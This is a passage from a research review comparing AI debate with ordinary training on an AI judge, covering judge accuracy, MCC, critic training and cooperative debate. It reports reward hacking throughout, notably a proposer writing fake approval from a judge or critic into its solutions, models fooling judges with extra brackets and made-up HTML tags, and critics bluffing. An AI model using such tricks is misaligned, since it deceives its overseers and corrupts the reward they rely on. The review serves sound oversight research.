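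Khan and colleagues had already found that model judges on this task were most accurate when they saw only quotations, less accurate when they saw quotations with arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. So the NYU gain could come mostly from showing the judge more of the story. That is useful, but it depends on having a hidden text and a program that checks quotations. More quotation won't help a judge that can already see everything but can't follow the reasoning.

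The researchers also tested whether the persuasive skills worked on a second judge, an untuned GPT-4o. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 across versions of the debater but only 0.51 across versions of the consultant, which suggests that the consultant had learned what convinces one particular judge. The comparison somewhat favours debate, because the consultant's win rate varied over a much narrower range, which tends to lower a correlation. Both judges are also OpenAI models and could share the same weaknesses. Still, the 0.98 correlation is hard to explain if the debater had only learned to exploit quirks of the first judge.

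An earlier result from the same group casts some doubt on the trend. In preliminary experiments with one speech per side, the NYU researchers compared 16 debaters, made by combining four models with four levels of best-of-N selection. Judge accuracy rose as the debaters improved, but it rose almost identically under double consultancy, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.38). Only one of the four models had undergone DPO, so most of the variation in skill came from other sources, and the final experiment is the better test of training. Even there, accuracy trended upward in the one-turn versions of single and ensembled consultancy. That trend was not significant (p > 0.15), but the data were too noisy to rule it out.

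The evidence is also confined to one kind of task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested prompted debaters on several kinds of task and found some evidence that judge accuracy rises with the debaters' ability. But its positive results for reading comprehension did not extend to other tasks, as Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge. The same paper also tested a setup in which the debater or consultant chose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a developer would use debate as a training signal. In that setup, the judge was less likely to endorse a wrong choice in a debate than in a consultancy, but also a little less likely to endorse a right one.

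### The second turn

The NYU researchers' judge was just as accurate after one turn of debate as after two. After their one-turn preliminary experiments, the researchers had expected the value of debate training to appear in longer debates, where the two sides could answer each other, because refutation was supposed to be the reason debate works.

Either the debaters didn't refute each other usefully, or their refutations didn't help the judge. The transcripts contain passages that look like refutation, such as accusations that the opponent misread a quotation, but Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that these affected the verdict.

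Khan and colleagues had found much the same with prompted debaters. They ran debates of up to six rounds, and model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell markedly after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed about the same. The extra rounds seem to have helped the side with the wrong answer at least as much as the side with the right one.

For a developer with a task and judge like these, the second turn wastes money at evaluation, where it doubles the number of speeches and the amount the judge reads. The saving from dropping it is less obvious in training. In the NYU sampling scheme, a two-turn debate takes nine speeches and yields three preference pairs, while a one-turn debate would take three speeches and yield one pair. Both take three speeches per pair, so dropping the second turn reduces generation only if the model can learn from fewer pairs. The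 judge would still read about a quarter less text per pair.

This doesn't carry over to games with a proposer and a critic, where the critique is itself a reply and removing it would leave no debate. It also doesn't show that replies are worthless to people. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, none of the 16 human judges who responded usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44 percent wanted more than three rounds. In 26 percent of the wrongly judged debates that the researchers examined, the debater with the correct answer had failed to respond adequately to its opponent. Poor choice of quotations was much more common, at 67 percent.

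### Would people gain as much as a model judge?

Neither the Anthropic nor the NYU team tested its trained debaters with human judges. If the purpose of debate is to help people supervise AI, an accuracy gain measured with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge is useful mainly for predicting how much human judges would gain.

Debates about stories hidden from the judge give the forecast some support. Khan and colleagues tested both human and model judges, and people were more accurate, at 88 percent against 76 for models. People also did much better with consultancy, at 78 percent against 54, so debate's advantage over consultancy was 10 points for people and 22 for models. People were less accurate with two debaters that the model judges had rated as weak. But their accuracy was very similar with both, even though the gap between those two debaters' ratings was more than twice the gap between the better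 one and the strongest debater. A higher rating from a model judge is therefore a rough guide to what helps people, but the size of a difference in ratings may mean very little.

The October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested human and AI judges on questions with no hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5, prompted but not trained to debate, argued for true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half the human judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

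Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate (p = 0.028) and barely changed with a single consultant, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the 9-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. The evidence that debate helped people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped them more than consultancy.

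Among the model judges, the effect depended on the model.

| Judge, with no belief implanted | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes, only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The researchers argue that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of these facts were probably in the models' training data, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy and could reduce it. When the researchers instructed a model to hold a false belief, debate often failed to correct that belief.

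If they are right, human judges should also become more accurate in the NYU setup, because people who haven't read the story lack the same information the model judge lacked. The size of the gain is much harder to predict. The 2026 study didn't use trained debaters, and none of the evidence on human judges covers debaters trained against a model's verdicts. Such debaters could have learned habits that persuade models but not people, or the reverse.

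In a direct test, people would judge debates from the first and last versions of the NYU debater. Researchers would need about 1,800 verdicts on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from, say, 74 to 78 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 verdicts in a study that took more than a thousand hours of annotators' time. At that pace, the test would take at least 550 hours, and those hours would cost far more than the few hundred dollars of compute needed to train the debater at today's prices.

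## Debate training against ordinary training on an AI judge

The NYU consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which no developer would ask of a model they meant to deploy. A developer without an answer key would normally use RLAIF, and in 2026 both Kenton and colleagues and Wells and colleagues made it the method that debate had to beat. (Wells and colleagues call their version consultancy, but their proposer chooses its own answer and trains on the judge's verdict, so it is RLAIF in all but name.)

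Ordinary training on an AI judge is a harder baseline for debate to beat than consultancy. Elasky and colleagues point out that consultancy can look artificially weak when a consultant is forced to defend an answer it would not endorse. Ordinary training is also a more realistic baseline. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use current models as judges when they train the next generation, because nobody can write a program that grades open-ended research, and people can't read attempts that run to millions of tokens quickly enough.

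Both teams also measured success mainly by proposer accuracy, not judge accuracy.

### Measuring a judge under pressure

The judge's accuracy still helps to explain why a run succeeds or fails, but the plain percentage can mislead. If 70 percent of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70 percent of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

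MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether solutions are correct scores 0. The invented figures below are for 100 solutions, 70 of them correct.

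| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 69 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Fooled by the critic | 21 of 70 | 28 of 30 | 49% | 0.25 |
| Approves everything | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% | 0 |

When the proposer fools the judge, the judge's accuracy falls only slightly, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well it tells correct answers from incorrect ones, falls by nearly half. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training, whichever player causes it.

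Testing the judge once before training isn't enough, because training rewards answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) ran 36 single-agent experiments with an AI judge as the only reward. As a check, it included a judge built to accept any answer written without the usual box around it. One model began exploiting this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A model that had not been primed to leave out the box did so only 5 times in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw. Whether a judge gets hacked therefore depends on what the model happens to try as well as on the judge.

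### DeepMind's result

On problems held out of training, the three methods reached the following peaks.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy of the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| RLVR (known answers) | 1 | 77.3% |

The judge solved 66.7 percent of these problems when it answered them itself, and the proposer started slightly below that. Most of the improvement over the starting model therefore came from ordinary training on the judge's scores, with debate adding about 2 points.

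Kenton and colleagues express the gain as a share of the distance between RLAIF and RLVR:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

Debate training recovered a little under half of the performance lost by using an AI judge instead of an answer key. That gain was only 2 points, because the whole gap was under 5 points.

The two methods differed more after accuracy peaked. In the RLAIF runs, the judge's scores kept rising while its MCC fell steadily, and the proposer's accuracy peaked early and then declined. With debate, MCC held up for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

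The RLAIF proposer learned to write remarks into its solutions as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such remarks, and by 60 percent nearly all of them did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments became less thorough, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters might be typed after lunch. The proposer reasoned that each of the first seven letters is either still on the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. This assumed that letter 9 would be typed first after lunch, but it might have been typed before lunch or might arrive after some of the others have been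 done. If k of the first seven letters are left on the pile, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over every possible pile gives 704. The proposer also made up approval for its answer, including the line "Bob can't find flaws", though no critic took part. The judge repeated the faulty assumption and accepted the answer.

In one debate from a run with a 100-word limit, the critic caught an error in the proposer's solution. The proposer needed a cubic equation to have three positive roots, but used a condition that guarantees only that the cubic's derivative has real roots. The critic pointed out that the cubic has just one real root at the proposer's supposed minimum, and the judge correctly rejected the solution.

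Kenton and colleagues also found a reason to expect hacking to dominate eventually if nothing counteracts it. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new problems was much smaller when rewards came from an AI judge than when they came from known answers. Tricks that fool the judge carry over to new problems more easily because they work on almost any question, unlike mathematical skills, which help only with some.

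### How solid the two points are

Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87 percent, but warn that this is overconfident. The calculation treats a model's repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, when they tend to succeed or fail together. If this correlation cut the effective sample size to a quarter, the same calculation would give about 93 percent.

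The peak scores are also uncertain because the researchers picked each run's best moment and used those same results as the run's score, so luck inflates the score. The width of the published intervals suggests that each debate run's peak was measured on about 1,600 sampled solutions, which gives a standard error of about 1 point. At that level of error, the best of ten equally good moments would look about 1.5 points better than it was. Luck probably inflated the RLAIF peaks less, because they were measured on about twice as many samples per run and didn't last as long. This could explain some of the 2-point difference. However, Kenton and colleagues report that debate's accuracy levelled off above the RLAIF peak, which one lucky moment would not explain.

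The 45 percent figure is even less certain because it depends on a single RLVR run. If the true ceiling were at either end of that run's 95 percent interval, debate would have recovered about 35 or 65 percent of the gap.

The debate and RLAIF runs also differed in more than the presence of a critic. The four debate runs used three different word limits and, in one case, a different prompt, and the researchers pooled them after checking that they behaved alike. All four used a quarter of the original learning rate. A model that changes more slowly also takes longer to learn how to fool the judge, so the lower rate could account for some of debate's stability. Kenton and colleagues don't report an RLAIF run at the lower rate, which would test this. I would be surprised if the rate explained all of the stability, since the debating proposer had improved more than the RLAIF proposer ever did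 and had mostly stopped improving without starting to decline.

Finally, all the problems were competition mathematics with a single final answer. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble recognising persuasive or flattering arguments on subjective questions. Developers most need an AI judge for those questions.

### What a stable peak is worth

RLAIF reaches 72.6 percent only if the developer stops training at the best moment, which Kenton and colleagues could find only because they had the correct answers. A developer who trains for too long gets a model that is less accurate than an earlier version and better at hiding its errors.

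The stopping point matters less with debate, because a developer can overshoot by many steps and still have a model close to its best. For that developer, the relevant difference is between debate's plateau and the score at which an RLAIF run happens to end, and it could be much larger than 2 points.

How much this is worth depends on the developer's alternatives. One is to pay experts to grade a sample of answers at intervals. The developer would need about 1,300 graded answers from each of two saved versions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point fall between them, or fewer if both versions answered the same questions. That is affordable for short mathematics problems but probably not for research projects. For future experiments on subjective tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of checking progress with a stronger AI judge that takes no part in the training.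 A stronger judge can be wrong too, but the model has had no chance to learn its weaknesses.

### When another turn helps

In some runs, the proposer could answer the critique before the judge decided. This showed no benefit in preliminary experiments with the standard judge, which was already reliable with one critique and so had little room to improve.

The rebuttal did help when Kenton and colleagues used the weakened judge, whose responses had to stay under fifty words. Judging was most stable, and the proposer most accurate, with a critique and a rebuttal, followed by a critique alone and then no critic. With the rebuttal, the proposer trained on the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained on the standard judge with a critique alone.

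This judge's verdicts were still worse than the standard judge's. Its MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate, which suggests that developers should worry more about how fast a judge deteriorates than how good it is at the start. A poor judge that doesn't get worse still favours correct solutions, though training takes longer to converge.

In its rebuttals, the proposer wrote in bold and capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. But the judge, which the critic's bluffs had easily swayed, went back to examining the mathematics.

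A developer can therefore partly replace judging with debating. Eight fifty-word verdicts total 400 words, compared with about 24,000 at the start of an RLAIF run with the standard judge. But the debaters, which are the larger model, have to write roughly twice as much for each solution that trains the proposer. The switch would lower the total cost only if judging had become the more expensive part of training.

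Rebuttals had mixed effects in experiments without training. When Elasky and colleagues removed rebuttals from prompted debates, the judge did no worse, though they left open whether rebuttals are useful in training. Arcadia Alignment tested 28 problems, using best-of-N selection to imitate training. A rebuttal raised the proposer's accuracy on programming tasks and on visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, but lowered it on formal proofs in Lean.

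### Cheaper ways to protect the judge

An opponent would be a poor investment if a small change to RLAIF protected the judge equally well. Kenton and colleagues tried two.

In the first, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem, and the one it preferred earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The researchers hoped that a correct solution would make it harder for a wrong one to look convincing. Instead, the proposer learned to hack the judge faster than in ordinary RLAIF, because the comparison efficiently trained it to satisfy the judge's preferences, which included things other than correctness. This was a preliminary experiment on the full dataset, with no problems held out.

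In the second, the proposer had to write its solution as numbered, length-limited steps so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary RLAIF and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the model put effort into the format that would otherwise have gone into the mathematics.

Two single-agent remedies failed, but others might work. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a penalty that steers training away from places where a small change to the weights changes the reward sharply. On school-level mathematics with a small AI judge, a model trained without the penalty soon learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The penalty reduced this, and training with a weaker judge and the penalty worked as well as training with a stronger judge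 and no penalty. But the judge could see the correct answer, so the experiment tested protection against formatting tricks more than against convincing wrong solutions. According to the paper, the penalty could also encourage hacking if the judge's errors lie in regions where the reward changes gradually. The penalty needs no critic, so it deserves a direct comparison with debate.

A developer could also spend the additional compute on the proposer's reasoning. Arcadia Alignment gave its proposer enough extra thinking to match the length of a full debate. The extra thinking raised accuracy on all three kinds of task. It beat debate on the Lean proofs, but debate did better on programming and the visual puzzles. Nobody has run the same comparison with trained debaters.

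### Why debate stopped short of the ceiling

Debate closed less than half of the gap to RLVR, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that the critic has limited influence over the judge. When they trained critics on the correct answers, learning to convince the judge of the right verdict was slower than learning to classify solutions. These critics had a harder task than usual, though, because they had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

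Elasky and colleagues found a similar obstacle in prompted debates. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of their five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic classified solutions better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critique without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can check both conditions cheaply before paying for a training run.

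Where debate helped, it mainly made the judge approve fewer wrong solutions. The share it wrongly approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often it rejected correct ones. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

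### The other experiment, and whether it disagrees

Wells and colleagues compared four ways of training the same proposer on the harder problems in MATH: on the judge's verdict alone, with one critique, with a full four-turn debate, and on the known answers (RLVR). Accuracy rose in every run. With the small Llama judge, the critique and full-debate runs both ended up between the judge-only and RLVR runs, as the researchers had predicted.

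The four methods gave similar results when the judge was the debaters' original model. That judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, so its verdicts were nearly as good as an answer key and a critic had little to add. Like DeepMind's experiments with rebuttals, this suggests that debate is worth using only when the judge makes enough mistakes.

The results come from one random seed. Wells and colleagues say they were to some extent aiming for a positive result, and they did not test how much the results depended on a line in the debaters' prompts about seeking the truth. They describe their findings as signs of life and do not claim that debate is the better method.

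The two experiments agree on the proposer's accuracy. Debate reduced judge hacking at DeepMind, while hacking got worse during debate training in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, but these results are compatible because different players did the hacking. DeepMind's RLAIF proposer got the judge to accept wrong answers, which a critic is well placed to prevent. In the other experiment, the critic got the judge to reject correct answers. The proposer trained there with only a judge kept improving throughout, so there was no decline for debate to prevent.

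Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the easier problems and the shortened reasoning. Both conditions could encourage bluffing. If 95 percent of solutions are correct, a critic that reports only real errors can win at most one debate in twenty. A critic with only 768 tokens to reason may not have room to find a subtle error. At DeepMind, about a quarter of the solutions were wrong even at the peak, and the critic could reason at length before speaking.

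That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critics hacked the judge on hard problems, with full reasoning, until the researchers imposed a word limit on critiques. The proposer's accuracy also collapsed in those early runs, which did not happen in Wells and colleagues' experiments. The word limit probably matters at least as much as the choice of problems. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game and expect similar behaviour with other models and tasks, and DeepMind's early runs support them.

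The teams also differ on how much it matters if the critic is dishonest. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They accept that it may lie, as long as the proposer's first answer improves, but are less comfortable with critics that win through emphatic language.

Adding a 100-word limit to Wells and colleagues' setup would help separate the two explanations. If the critic stopped bluffing, the length of its speeches would have been the main problem. If it kept bluffing in fewer words, the easy problems or the short reasoning would be more likely causes.

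## Whether the opponent has to be trained

In the debate runs that beat ordinary training on an AI judge, the critic was trained alongside the proposer. The gain could have come from having a critic at all or from training it. Comparing these runs with ones that use a fixed critic, which the developer prompts but never trains, helps distinguish between the two explanations.

A fixed critic would also be cheaper than one that learns. At the prices of the $250 run, with one critique per solution and leaving out the judge, 100 steps would cost about $63 for the proposer alone, $103 with a fixed critic and $149 with a critic that learns. Freezing the critic saves only about half of the added compute because it still has to read each solution and write a critique.

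A fixed critic would also make training more efficient and stable. DeepMind's way of branching debates takes about three written responses and 16 verdicts for each solution that trains the proposer. With a fixed critic, two responses and eight verdicts would be enough, and the whole batch would consist of solutions that train the proposer. Changes in the critic would no longer shift the proposer's reward, and the critic couldn't learn to bluff. The run would in effect be single-agent reinforcement learning, with the critic and judge together forming a more elaborate grader.

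### Selection as a substitute for training

Arcadia Alignment compared fixed and improving critics without training either player, using best-of-N selection as Khan and colleagues had in 2024. In the 2024 study, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but both sides improved together, so the study couldn't show whether the opponent's improvement mattered.

Arcadia Alignment's version lets each player improve separately. For every question, it works as follows.

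1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions.
2. The same model writes 50 critiques of each solution. In the longer game, it also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
3. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, reads each debate and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The probability of "yes" is the proposer's score.
4. For each solution, the critic puts more weight on the critiques that produce the lowest scores. The weighted average becomes the solution's score.
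5. The proposer puts more weight on the solutions that keep the highest scores. The experimenters then calculate how likely the chosen solution is to be correct.

In the longer game, the proposer also favours its highest-scoring rebuttals before the critic's weights apply.

The weights imitate drawing n outputs at random, with replacement, and keeping the best. If an output has rank r among N outputs, counting from the worst, the chance of keeping it is

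P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks higher, and the second removes the cases in which every draw ranks lower. When n is 1, all outputs are equally likely, which represents an unoptimized player. A larger n represents a stronger player and doesn't require generating new text. The same formula applies to the critic, with the ranking reversed.

Suppose a question has two solutions, A (right) and B (wrong), and each has two critiques. Without a critique, the judge gives A 75 percent and B 85 percent. One critique of A lowers its score to 70 percent, and the other lowers it to 60. One critique of B is so vague that B's score rises to 90 percent, while the other contains a counterexample and lowers it to 20. If a player draws twice from its two options, with replacement, and keeps the better draw, it ends up with its better option three-quarters of the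 time.

| Invented example | Score of A (right) | Score of B (wrong) | Chance that the proposer picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 75% | 85% | 25% |
| Unoptimized critic | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| Critic that keeps the better of two draws | 62.5% | 37.5% | 75% |

Adding a critic reverses the order of the two solutions, putting A ahead. Optimizing the critic widens A's lead but doesn't change the proposer's choice. A stronger critic helps only if it changes the order. If the counterexample had lowered B's score to just 50 percent, B would still have led 70 to 65 with the unoptimized critic, but would have trailed 60 to 62.5 with the optimized one.

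### Adding a critic and optimizing it

Arcadia Alignment chose 28 questions that Sonnet solved more than 5 but at most 60 percent of the time. They came from LiveCodeBench (programming contests), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof).

Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1. On LiveCodeBench, the judge approved more solutions as selection grew stronger, but fewer of them were correct. Adding an unoptimized critic reduced this judge hacking on LiveCodeBench and miniF2F, lowering the judge's scores for the proposer and raising the proposer's accuracy.

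Optimizing the critic with best-of-10 then made almost no difference on any of the three datasets. Optimizing the rebuttals also made almost no difference. Results were similar with other debaters and judges, and with 30 questions drawn at random from those Sonnet sometimes solved. On miniF2F, extra thinking still beat both kinds of critic.

This null result doesn't rule out a small benefit, because the estimates become noisier as either player gets stronger. In a best-of-10 selection from 50 critiques, about 65 percent of the weight falls on the five harshest, and the proposer's choice depends just as heavily on five of its 50 solutions. On LiveCodeBench with rebuttals, optimizing the critic seemed to help slightly, but the effect was within the margin of error. Arcadia Alignment leaves open whether critic optimization is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

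It did help on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, where the better critiques gave the judge a specific counterexample. One question asked for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1) because it fitted the sample in the problem. A weak critique calculated 6 steps for two arms of length 1 and noted that the formula also gives 6, which left the judge 59 percent confident in the solution. A strong critique calculated 4 steps for the same case, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

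The true answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. The strong critique therefore led the judge to the right verdict with a wrong calculation. On another question, even the strongest critic couldn't find an input that made a faulty program fail, and optimizing the critic lowered the proposer's accuracy.

The unoptimized critic also did better than it would have with a single critique, because its score for each solution averaged over many critiques. A follow-up analysis in a comment on Arcadia Alignment's post measured the effects of averaging and of choosing the harshest critiques separately. It found a large effect from averaging and very little from choosing the harshest, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

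That weakens the cost argument for a fixed critic. At the prices of the $250 run, each extra critique per solution adds about $40 per 100 steps, plus the cost of another judge call. A fixed critic that wrote two critiques of every solution would cost about $143, nearly as much as a trained critic that wrote one. But a training run may not need the extra critiques, because noise in individual rewards partly averages out over many updates.

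### What the test costs

The full tree takes about 52,500 calls to the debater model per question. Arcadia Alignment estimates that this costs roughly $500 per question with Sonnet, plus $3 for the judge. At that rate, the 28 questions would cost about $14,000, enough to pay for more than fifty runs at $250 each.

The comparison shows that an experiment can be expensive even without reinforcement learning. Those runs used a much smaller model, so training Sonnet would not necessarily be cheaper. Rebuttals account for 50,000 of the calls. Without them, a question takes 2,550 calls, which would cost about $25 at the same average price, or $700 for all 28 questions. That is enough to compare a fixed critic with an optimized one. The same tree also covers every combination of proposer and critic strength, whereas training would need a separate run for each combination and repeat runs to check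 whether the results were due to chance.

### DeepMind's frozen critics

Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. In preliminary experiments, they trained the proposer against frozen critic models accessed through an API, and the results were similar to those of RLAIF or worse.

This evidence is more relevant than a simulation because it comes from actual training, but the paper reports it in one sentence, without figures. It doesn't name the frozen critics, give their prompts or say whether they had word limits. It also doesn't say whether accuracy failed to rise above the RLAIF peak or rose and then collapsed.

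The two results could differ because best-of-N applies less optimization pressure than training. Best-of-10 can make any output at most ten times as likely, so a trick that appears in one solution in 10,000 would appear in at most one in 1,000 after selection. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. In DeepMind's RLAIF runs, nearly all of the proposer's solutions came to include made-up remarks from the judge or a critic.

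Arcadia Alignment argues that its selection was strong enough to be informative, because it raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 points and produced judge hacking in some settings, which shows that the proposer could exploit a judge working alone. The proposer mostly did not exploit the judge when a prompted critic was present, although a few accuracy curves had begun to turn downward. The group suggests that optimizing the critic may help only after the proposer has learned to beat the fixed critic.

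Selection also treats every question separately, whereas during training a proposer meets the same fixed critic on question after question and can learn which kinds of error the critic misses. A frozen critic paired with a frozen judge is a fixed source of reward, and Kenton and colleagues expect strong optimization against any such source to find its flaws, however intelligent it is.

Both explanations imply that a frozen critic should help at first and fail later. If DeepMind's frozen critics never helped at all, the critics may have been the problem. Early in DeepMind's main debate runs, the critic often conceded, and a frozen critic that conceded as often would give the judge little reason to reject anything. Arcadia Alignment's prompt forbade the critic to concede, and its critics helped even though they wrote without private reasoning and often raised several false objections before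 finding a real one.

### When an untrained critic is good enough

Elasky and colleagues provide the best evidence on what makes an untrained critic useful. Their critic is free to agree with the solution. Their June 2026 update covers eight combinations of task and models. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 as it sees more of the debate.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | With the critic's opening | With rebuttals too |
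|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

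The critic's opening statement provides nearly all of the gain, so a developer who wants better labels can stop after one critique.

Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight when they compare debate with a consultant who keeps defending the solution. For someone deciding whether to add a critic to RLAIF, a judge who sees only the solution is a better baseline. Against that baseline, the critic clearly helped in four cases. In the fifth, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge scored 0.75 both with debate and with the solution alone. Debate beat the consultant there only because the consultant's extra arguments lowered the judge's score to 0.68.

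For debate to work, the critic needs an advantage over the judge. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them. Elasky and colleagues found that gap in all five of their original pairings, but debate still failed in two. Seeing a critique also made the judges in those two less careful. In the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution for itself in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

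DeepMind's experiment with known answers suggests that training might turn a poor critic into a useful one, but training the critic does not make the judge check its claims.

Even where debate helped, the judge relied heavily on the critic. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it gets right, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of this difference arises because critics make more mistakes on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly rubber-stamping the critic's view. This does little harm if the critic is usually right and isn't rewarded for winning. Training the critic to win would reward it for exploiting the judge's trust, which is a reason to leave it untrained when the judge relies on it this heavily.

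In a comment on the post, a researcher from earlier debate experiments objected that the game was a "scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate. The authors agreed that it isn't adversarial and said they wanted to train models on both kinds of game. For a developer who only wants better rewards, a scaffolded grader may be enough, at least until the proposer learns to fool it.

Training the critic looks more worthwhile when it can't win by bluffing. In the game designed by Wu et al., the critic names one likely error, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that breaks a program, and earns a reward only if an outside validator confirms that the error is real. Critics that kept learning were more effective in this game than fixed ones. Debate is meant for tasks that have no such validator, but a judge that reliably checked specific claims would serve much the same purpose.

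A developer could also train the critic for part of the run and then freeze it. The critic in DeepMind's cross-play test showed clear improvement only during the first quarter of training, so its later updates, which used half of each batch, may have added little. Nobody has tried freezing the critic at that point. The proposer kept improving until about 40 percent of the way through, and it might have learned to get past a frozen critic.

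## Cooperative debaters compared with fine-tuning a single model

In cooperative debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. No copy has a side to defend, and there is no judge. The group's answer is the one that most copies end up with.

Researchers have also trained models for cooperative debate, mainly to improve their reasoning. Their papers are useful on cost because several compare debate training with fine-tuning a single model, and one reports GPU-hours. But they can't show whether an opponent stops a model from misleading its judge. Most of these methods base the reward on known answers or a majority vote, so there is no judge to mislead. The exception, MAPoRL, scores answers with a learned verifier, but its agents mostly gain or lose together, so they gain little reward by exposing a mistake that the verifier missed.

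### Why discussion has to beat a vote

Majority voting is the simplest way to combine several answers. The answers are sampled independently, and the most common one is chosen. Discussion takes more compute, since five agents that each revise their answer once write ten responses, twice as many as a majority vote among five agents.

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra responses help models trained only to solve problems alone. On four mathematics benchmarks, five copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 52.8 percent by voting and 52.9 percent after a round of discussion. Five copies of Qwen3-8B averaged 54.2 percent by voting and 53.6 percent after discussion.

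Conformity is one reason. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that on a set of hard arithmetic problems, at least one copy of Ministral-3-8B found the correct answer 53.0 percent of the time, but the group gave the correct answer only 20.7 percent of the time. A vote without discussion would also have lost some of those answers, so discussion doesn't explain the whole gap.

Liu, Chen and colleagues explain the weak results with a model of how beliefs change. Let p be an agent's belief in the correct answer. After one round, its expected value is

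E[p_new] = p + δ / (S + C)

Here S is the weight of evidence the agent already holds, and C is the weight that one round adds. δ measures how much the agent's own checking of the arguments favours the correct answer, beyond what its existing belief predicts. If δ is zero, discussion changes nothing on average, because the other copies are right only as often as the agent. If S is 10, C is 5 and δ is 0.9, the first round adds 0.06 to p. The second adds 0.045, because S has grown to 15.

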